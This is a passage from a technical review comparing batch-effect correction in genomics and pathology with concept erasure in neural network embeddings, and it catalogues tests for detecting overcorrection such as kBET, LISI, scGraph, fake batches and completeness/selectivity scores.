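| Best pathology model | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.919 | 0.881 |

GLMP was better only on lung images from a new hospital, and only slightly. The lymph node results also show that embeddings can contain a detectable hospital signature without harming predictions. Virchow2, one of the pathology models, had an AUROC for tumours of 0.993 at both familiar and new hospitals, even though the hospital could be identified almost perfectly from its embeddings. For the new-hospital test, each classifier was trained on data from a single hospital, so it could not exploit a correlation between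 hospital and tumour.

Tumour tissue is also relatively easy to describe in words. The comparison did not include subtler targets, such as mutations, whose descriptions may leave out the relevant detail.

### Corrections for new hospitals

Murchan and colleagues adjusted data from a whole batch of new patients to match their training data, but a hospital may send only one slide for diagnosis. LEACE could edit that slide's embedding, but it would remove only the directions along which the training hospitals differ. If those hospitals differ in how they stain slides and the new hospital cuts thicker sections, the effect of thickness could remain.

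Changing the embeddings through further training requires no hospital label at the time of use, but results vary. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training of six pathology models lowered AUROC at new hospitals in 9 of 12 comparisons. By contrast, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an adversarial adapter added to frozen models made the hospital much harder to predict while maintaining or improving disease classification, particularly on unfamiliar data. Given the earlier argument about forced overlap, the outcome may depend on whether the training hospitals have similar mixes of disease.

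*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead fine-tunes the models to reduce the influence of stain and scanner. It uses the robustness index from the 2026 benchmark, which measures how much an embedding's neighbourhoods reflect biology rather than the hospital. The index rose for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366. On one group of cancer images, however, every model's patches became slightly less likely to have neighbours of the same tissue class.

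Kiepura and colleagues found that in text, too, erasing a document's source or language from its embedding can improve search even when nonlinear probes can still recover that information. But text has the advantage that translation can produce a balanced collection, with every document in both languages.

The nearest equivalent in pathology is to scan one slide on several machines. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues cite an experiment in which embeddings of the same slides varied substantially across stains and scanners. These repeated embeddings could serve as replicates for estimating the directions to erase, although this is an inference from RUV-III. They would not capture differences that arise before staining, such as how a hospital fixes and cuts its tissue.

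## Tests that show whether a correction removed too much

For the tissue images and brain scans, prediction accuracy alone could not show whether a correction had removed a shortcut or real signal. Genomics researchers have developed several tests that help distinguish the two, and most have a counterpart for neural networks. Analysts need to run more than one, because a bad correction can pass any single test.

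### Counting before correcting

The cheapest test needs no correction at all. The analyst counts the samples for each combination of Z and Y. The chest-radiograph data discussed earlier give this table:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Chest tube | 1,253 | 170 |
| No chest tube | 1,943 | 15,871 |

The correlation between tube and pneumothorax is 0.54. By the 1 − ρ² formula, removing the whole average difference between images with and without a tube would also remove 29% of the pneumothorax difference in any dimension that responds to pneumothorax but not to the tube. Only 170 images in the table show a tube without a pneumothorax, and a within-group correction depends heavily on them.

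This test applies unchanged to neural networks because it uses only the labels, but it misses any variable that nobody recorded. In the mouse ENCODE dispute, the critics had to reconstruct the batches from the raw sequencing files before they could make such a table. Yu and colleagues warn of a similar problem in studies that follow people over time, where processing date often coincides with length of exposure.

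### Mixing scores

After a correction, analysts usually measure how well the batches mix. Three scores are common:

- *kBET* picks cells at random and finds each one's nearest neighbours. A chi-squared test then compares the neighbours' batches with the batches in the whole data set. The score is the share of neighbourhoods that differ significantly, so 0 is best.
- *LISI* estimates how many batches a neighbourhood effectively contains, as 1 divided by the sum of the squared batch shares. With two equal batches, 2 is best.
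- The *silhouette* compares a cell's average distance to its own batch (a) with its average distance to the nearest other batch (b), as (b − a) / max(a, b). A value near 0 suggests overlap, so the batch score is 1 minus the absolute value, and 1 is best.

Suppose a data set has two equal batches, and 35 of a cell's 50 neighbours come from one of them. The chi-squared statistic is 8, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so kBET counts the neighbourhood as badly mixed. The same neighbourhood has a LISI of 1.72.

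All three scores would be nearly perfect if a correction replaced every reading with a random number. Analysts therefore pair them with a score for how well the correction preserves biology, such as the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares clusters in the corrected data with known cell types. The ARI is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Tran, Ang and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 methods using both kinds of score and recommended Harmony, Seurat and LIGER. But in *Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings from single-cell transcriptomic data*, LIGER had a competitive kBET score and a low ARI, which suggests that it mixed batches partly by mixing cell types.

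Mixing scores can also miss batch effects. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used a silhouette to judge batch removal. They showed that it fails when batches come in groups. Suppose samples 1 and 2 overlap completely, as do samples 3 and 4, but the two pairs lie far apart. A cell is on average 1 unit from cells in its own sample and in the overlapping sample, and 10 units from cells in the other pair. The silhouette compares a, the mean distance to cells in the same sample, with b, the mean distance to cells in the nearest other sample. Both are 1, so the batch score is a perfect 1. They propose averaging b over all the other samples instead, which raises it to 7 and lowers the score to 0.14.

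They found the same failure in bone marrow cells from four donors at two sites, where the silhouette favoured embeddings with stronger batch effects. To measure batch removal, they recommend either their modified silhouette or a version of LISI computed within each cell type, alongside ARI. In a simulation with neither batch effects nor differences between cell types, ARI detected the overcorrection.

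The result also depends on the space used to measure distance. *BEENE* reports that, for two uncorrected technical replicates of mouse stem cells, kBET rejected 80% of neighbourhoods in principal component space and 100% in a neural network embedding. Linear and nonlinear probes can disagree about an erased concept in the same way.

### A high score for a distorted embedding

Adding a biology score does not fully solve the problem. In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) trained a small network, Islander, to predict cell types from gene expression and used its last hidden layer as the embedding. They gave Islander no batch labels and compared it with 13 other methods on 11 atlases containing more than 3.5 million cells.

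The table shows some results for human fetal lung cells. The overall score weights biology at 60% and batch removal at 40%. Wang and colleagues developed scGraph, the measure in the last column, to detect distortion.

| Embedding | Batch removal | Biology | Overall | scGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islander | 0.616 | 0.851 | 0.757 | −0.011 |
| scANVI | 0.633 | 0.673 | 0.657 | 0.585 |
| Original atlas | 0.516 | 0.667 | 0.607 | 0.500 |
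| BBKNN | 0.406 | 0.571 | 0.505 | 0.693 |

Islander's lead came entirely from the biology score, which measures agreement with the labels that Islander had learned. Several types of fibroblast (cells that build connective tissue) form a continuum in the original atlas, but Islander's embedding split them into separate clusters, whose positions changed with each training run. Across three runs with almost equal scores, the five cell types nearest to airway fibroblasts in each run included 14 different types in total, out of a possible 15. When Wang and colleagues scored Islander with 14 broad cell types instead of the original 144, its overall score fell to 0.523, below the 0.557 for principal components with no correction.

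scGraph checks the relations between cell types:

1. Within each batch, measure the distances between the average positions of the cell types.
2. Average these distances across batches.
3. Correlate them with the distances in the corrected embedding, giving more weight to close neighbours.

scGraph measures its reference distances within each batch, so a shift that affects a whole batch equally does not change them, and the reference needs no batch correction. Islander had the lowest scGraph score in all 11 atlases. But the reference distances come from principal components, so scGraph favours embeddings that resemble them. It may also favour the method used to produce the cell-type labels, which was BBKNN for the fetal lung atlas. The batches in that atlas also corresponded to stages of development, so a method that mixed them thoroughly would have removed developmental differences too.

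An overcorrection score alone has the opposite weakness, because a method can score well without bringing cells of the same type together. In *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation*, Scanorama failed in this way but had the lowest overcorrection score of the methods tested, 0.012.

A comparable measure for networks could use the distances between professions. Before erasing gender, a researcher would compute these distances separately for women's and men's biographies and average the two sets, then compare the averages with the distances after erasure. This could detect an eraser that keeps professions separable but changes the distances between them.

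### Probes at chance

Researchers usually test an eraser by checking whether a probe for the concept falls to chance accuracy. This test corresponds to a mixing score in batch correction and has the same main weakness, because setting every embedding to zero would pass. LEACE guarantees that a linear probe will do no better than chance on the data used to fit the eraser, so testing it with a linear probe is informative only on held-out data.

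The proof in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* shows that a linear probe refitted without regularisation gives the same result after LEACE as after SAL, although SAL did far more damage in the concept-scrubbing experiment. Researchers who edit a working network therefore also need to measure how its unchanged later layers behave.

A probe at chance also says nothing about the task, and it can hide leakage that conditional AUROC would reveal.

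### Correcting fake batches

A correction should leave data almost unchanged if they contain no batch effect. Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, tested this with data sets from human blood and intestine and from mouse brain and heart. They randomly split the cells of each data set in half, labelled the halves as batches and ran eight correction methods. They repeated this 25 times and compared clusters, nearest neighbours and gene tests before and after correction. This test removes the batch effect but keeps the real signal, which the random-number check for ComBat removes.

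On one set of blood cells, the clusters after ComBat and Harmony closely matched the originals, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.93 and 0.92, while Seurat scored 0.82. For the mouse brain, ComBat and Harmony both scored 0.78 and Seurat scored 0.71. The other five methods scored considerably lower on every data set. After scVI, LIGER or the mutual-nearest-neighbours method (MNN), on average none of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours were among its original 30.

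For comparison, Antonsson and Melsted discarded half the sequencing reads in one fake batch and applied no correction. In the two data sets where they tried this, only ComBat and Harmony consistently changed the clusters less than discarding those reads did.

Correction also changed the results of gene tests. In the uncorrected blood data, 179 of 2,000 genes differed significantly between B cells and a type of T cell, or 154 when the statistical model included the fake batch. After MNN or Seurat, more than 800 did. ComBat also produced too many significant genes when the model included the batch. In the intestinal data, the number of significant genes rose from about 200 to about 1,900 after ComBat, MNN or Seurat. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers used the corrected data only to form clusters and tested the original counts. This supports the earlier advice to include the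 batch in the final model.

Antonsson and Melsted recommend only Harmony. They noticed that it was the only method designed to correct less where batches are already locally mixed, and it did worse when they tried to turn this feature off. But a method that does nothing would pass their test perfectly. The test also can't detect forced overlap, because random halves contain the same cell types in nearly the same proportions. Harmony had that problem with the human immune cells in the earlier benchmark.

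An analyst can make the test harder by unbalancing the fake batches, for example by putting 80% of the diseased samples and 20% of the healthy ones in one batch. There is still no technical difference to remove, so any loss of the disease difference is overcorrection. Centring would shrink the disease difference to 64% of its original size, as in the earlier example.

### Erasing a random or absent concept

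The same idea gives three tests for erasers. They are inferences from the genomic test and the formulas for LEACE.

In one test, the researcher gives each text a random 0 or 1 and fits an eraser to that label. The label covaries with the embedding only by chance, but LEACE still deletes a whole direction, because it must reduce the covariance in the fitting data to exactly zero. After whitening, a chance covariance is equally likely to point in any direction, so erasure in d dimensions removes on average 1/d of the variance in Y that a linear regression could explain. For BERT, which has 768 dimensions, that is about 0.1%. Erasing a random label with 41 classes would remove 40 directions, or about 5%.

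A difference between class means that arises by chance tends to lie along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Deleting it with mean projection may therefore do more harm than deleting the control's random subspace, which is equally likely to lie in any direction.

One test uses a random label that correlates with the task, made by copying the task label and flipping it in 20% of texts. This recreates the earlier worst case, in which the embedding contains information about the concept only through the task. In a large sample, LEACE would leave a linear classifier with almost no task signal, because removing the label overall requires removing that signal too. TC-LEACE would do little damage, because the label and the embedding covary only by chance within each task group. Before erasing a real concept, a researcher can check for this case by training probes for the concept within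 each task group. If the probes do no better than chance, there is nothing for within-group removal to remove.

A researcher can test an eraser on data in which the concept does not vary. For example, they can fit an eraser for language to a bilingual collection and apply it to a collection written entirely in English. Search results should stay the same unless the eraser also deletes content that lies along the language direction.

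### Genes that should stay stable

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-informed evaluation of batch correction for single-cell omics data with overcorrection awareness*, developed a test, RBET, based on genes whose expression should be similar in all batches. It has two steps:

1. Choose reference genes, either from published housekeeping genes for the tissue or from genes that are stable within and between clusters in the data.
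2. Reduce the corrected readings of these genes to two dimensions and test whether the batches have different distributions. A lower score is better.

Hu and colleagues simulated two batches with nine cell types, then created overcorrection by increasing k, the number of neighbours that Seurat used for its correction. RBET improved until k reached 3 and then steadily worsened. At k = 200, one type of monocyte had split into two clusters, and a rare type of immune cell had merged with some of the T cells. The reference genes had also lost variation that a good correction would have preserved. kBET and LISI showed no such turning point. RBET was also more useful for strong batch effects. In a set of T cells from 40 tumour samples, kBET gave all six correction tools the worst possible score of 1, so it could not rank them.

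Hu and colleagues judged that RBET identified the best tool in all six real data sets, while kBET and LISI each did so in three. They based this judgment on later analyses, such as whether the inferred path of cell development matched known biology. Such analyses are more informative than another mixing score, but the result depends on which ones they chose.

RBET has the same weakness as RUV, since a supposedly stable gene may respond to the disease. It also evaluates only the reference genes, so a correction that removed the disease signal from other genes but left the reference genes intact would pass. An analyst who used the same genes to fit the correction cannot treat the result as independent evidence.

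In a network, labelled features from a sparse autoencoder could take the place of reference genes. The researcher would choose features unrelated to the concept or the task and check that erasure leaves their values unchanged. But the labels can be wrong, and erasure could still hurt performance on the task without affecting the chosen features.

### Signals that should survive

A positive control tests for loss more directly, because the analyst knows in advance what the corrected data should contain. In the study that reported LIGER's low ARI, for example, the researchers created one by deleting insulin-producing beta cells from four of five pancreas batches. A method that forces the batches to overlap would mix the remaining beta cells with other types. The study's own method, scETM, kept cell types well separated, with an ARI of 0.93. Its silhouette by cell type, where higher values mean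 better separation, was 0.54 for beta cells and 0.35 overall.

Another test is to add a known effect to the data and check whether it can still be detected after correction. Goh and Wong (2017) did this in *Protein complex-based analysis is resistant to the obfuscating consequences of batch effects*, using 100 simulated protein data sets, each with four samples from each of two classes. They added class differences to 20% of the proteins and a batch effect of varying size to all of them. Each batch held half of each class, so the design was balanced. ComBat improved overall detection of the added class differences but did not fully restore it, and it tended to increase the share of false positives among the detected proteins. Each batch had only two samples from each class, so the estimated batch effects must have been noisy.

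For a network, before looking at any results, the researcher can list concepts that correlate with the erased one but should survive. For gender in biographies, the list might include profession, seniority and field of study. The researcher then measures each with a probe before and after erasure. Pont and Garth's interference score does this for one concept at a time, and the SPLINCE experiments on Llama did it for factual gender. This test can't detect damage to a concept that isn't on the list.

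A signal planted in 768-dimensional embeddings along a random direction would survive nearly any erasure of a single direction, because it would be almost perpendicular to the erased one. A harder test is to plant the signal in the text. The researcher could add a sentence about an award to 80% of the men's biographies and 20% of the women's, erase gender, and see whether a probe can still detect the award.

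### Completeness and selectivity

Network researchers have also developed a pair of measures that resemble the scores for batch removal and biology. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, define *completeness* as how fully an edit changes its target, and *selectivity* as how little it changes other properties. They measure both with *validation probes*, which they train on separate data in which the two properties are independent. This prevents a probe for one property from relying on the other. For an edit that removes a concept with k values:

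completeness = 1 − k / (k − 1) × (distance of the probe's prediction from equal probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − (change in the prediction of another property) / (largest possible change)

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The distance between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Suppose an edit changes the predicted probability that a noun is singular from 0.9 to 0.6. The new prediction is 0.1 from an equal split, so completeness is 0.8. If the edit also changes the probability for another two-valued property from 0.7 to 0.6, selectivity is 0.86 and reliability is 0.83.

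Reliability is a harmonic mean, so an edit that does nothing scores 0. A weighted average like the one in the Islander comparison would give 0.6 to a correction that preserved biology perfectly but removed no batch effect.

Canby and colleagues edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The other property they studied was whether a different noun just before the verb is singular or plural, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The table shows four of the six methods they tested, each at its most reliable setting in the final layer.

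| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Changes singular to plural or the reverse, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes singular to plural or the reverse, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

In layers 1 to 9, FGSM and two similar nonlinear methods were the most reliable, and AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues conclude that replacing a concept's value is a better way to test a network than removing the concept.

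The low completeness of INLP and RLACE may partly be an artefact of the formula. Suppose that after erasure the probe still assigns 95% probability to either singular or plural, but its predictions are unrelated to the subject's actual number. The concept is gone, yet completeness is only 0.1 because each prediction is far from 50%. Canby and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that removal produces embeddings unlike any in the probes' training data. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the probes were never trained on examples without one. Refitting the probes after erasure would show whether information about number remains.

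Selectivity also depends on the aim of the erasure. If two properties are correlated, removing one overall must also change the other, so a perfect score is impossible. The comparison did not include LEACE. Canby and colleagues note that the RAVEL benchmark offers a similar evaluation for edits that copy part of one input's embedding into another's. They also warn that some probing research uses "selectivity" to mean the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on nonsense labels, which evaluates the probe rather than the edit.

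### Testing where Z and Y are independent

A balanced test set helps show whether erasure removed a shortcut or real signal. A researcher can set aside 100 biographies from the earlier collection for each combination of gender and profession, so that gender doesn't help predict profession in the test set. Erasure has probably removed a shortcut if a classifier's accuracy falls on the original mix but rises on the balanced set, and real signal if accuracy falls on both. With 400 biographies, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small losses would be hard to detect.

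When a genomic data set is too small to balance, an analyst can compare the group difference within batches with the pooled difference after correction. In the earlier 80% example, the groups differ by 1 within each batch, but the pooled difference after centring is only 0.64. When batch and group are positively correlated, a pooled difference smaller than the within-batch difference suggests overcorrection. The comparison requires at least one batch that contains both groups, and it can mislead if the batch affects the groups differently.

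### What each test catches and misses

An asterisk marks a network counterpart that apparently nobody has yet tested.

| Diagnostic | Failure caught | Network counterpart | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of Z against Y | Confounding, before any correction | The same table for concept and task | Unrecorded variables |
| Mixing scores | Undercorrection | Probe for the concept at chance | Destroyed biology also mixes well |
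| Agreement with known cell types | Merged cell types | Task accuracy after erasure | Methods fitted to the same labels |
| scGraph | Distorted relations between cell types | Distances between professions within each gender\* | Favours embeddings like its reference |
| Fake batches, balanced | Changes when there is nothing to correct | Erasing a random label\* | Forced overlap; doing nothing passes |
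| Fake batches, unbalanced | Overcorrection caused by correlation | Erasing a random label that correlates with the task\* | Effects of real batch differences |
| Reference genes (RBET) | Remaining batch effects and distortion of stable genes | Features unrelated to concept and task\* | Losses in all other genes |
| Cell type kept in one batch | Forced overlap | Removing male nurses before fitting an eraser\* | Cell types unlike the one chosen |
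| Planted effect | Loss of a known signal, false positives | Sentence added to some texts\* | Real signals unlike the planted one |
| Known biology that should survive | Loss of real signal | List of correlated concepts, measured by probes | Anything not on the list |
| Within-batch against pooled difference | Over- and undercorrection | Task difference within each concept value\* | Batch effects that differ between groups |
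| Balanced test data | Lost signal mistaken for a lost shortcut | Balanced test texts | Small samples, other correlations |
| Batch and biology scores together | Too much or too little removal | Completeness and selectivity | Confident predictions that carry no information |
| Data without the nuisance | Unnecessary changes | Applying a language eraser to English-only text\* | Damage that appears only when the concept varies |
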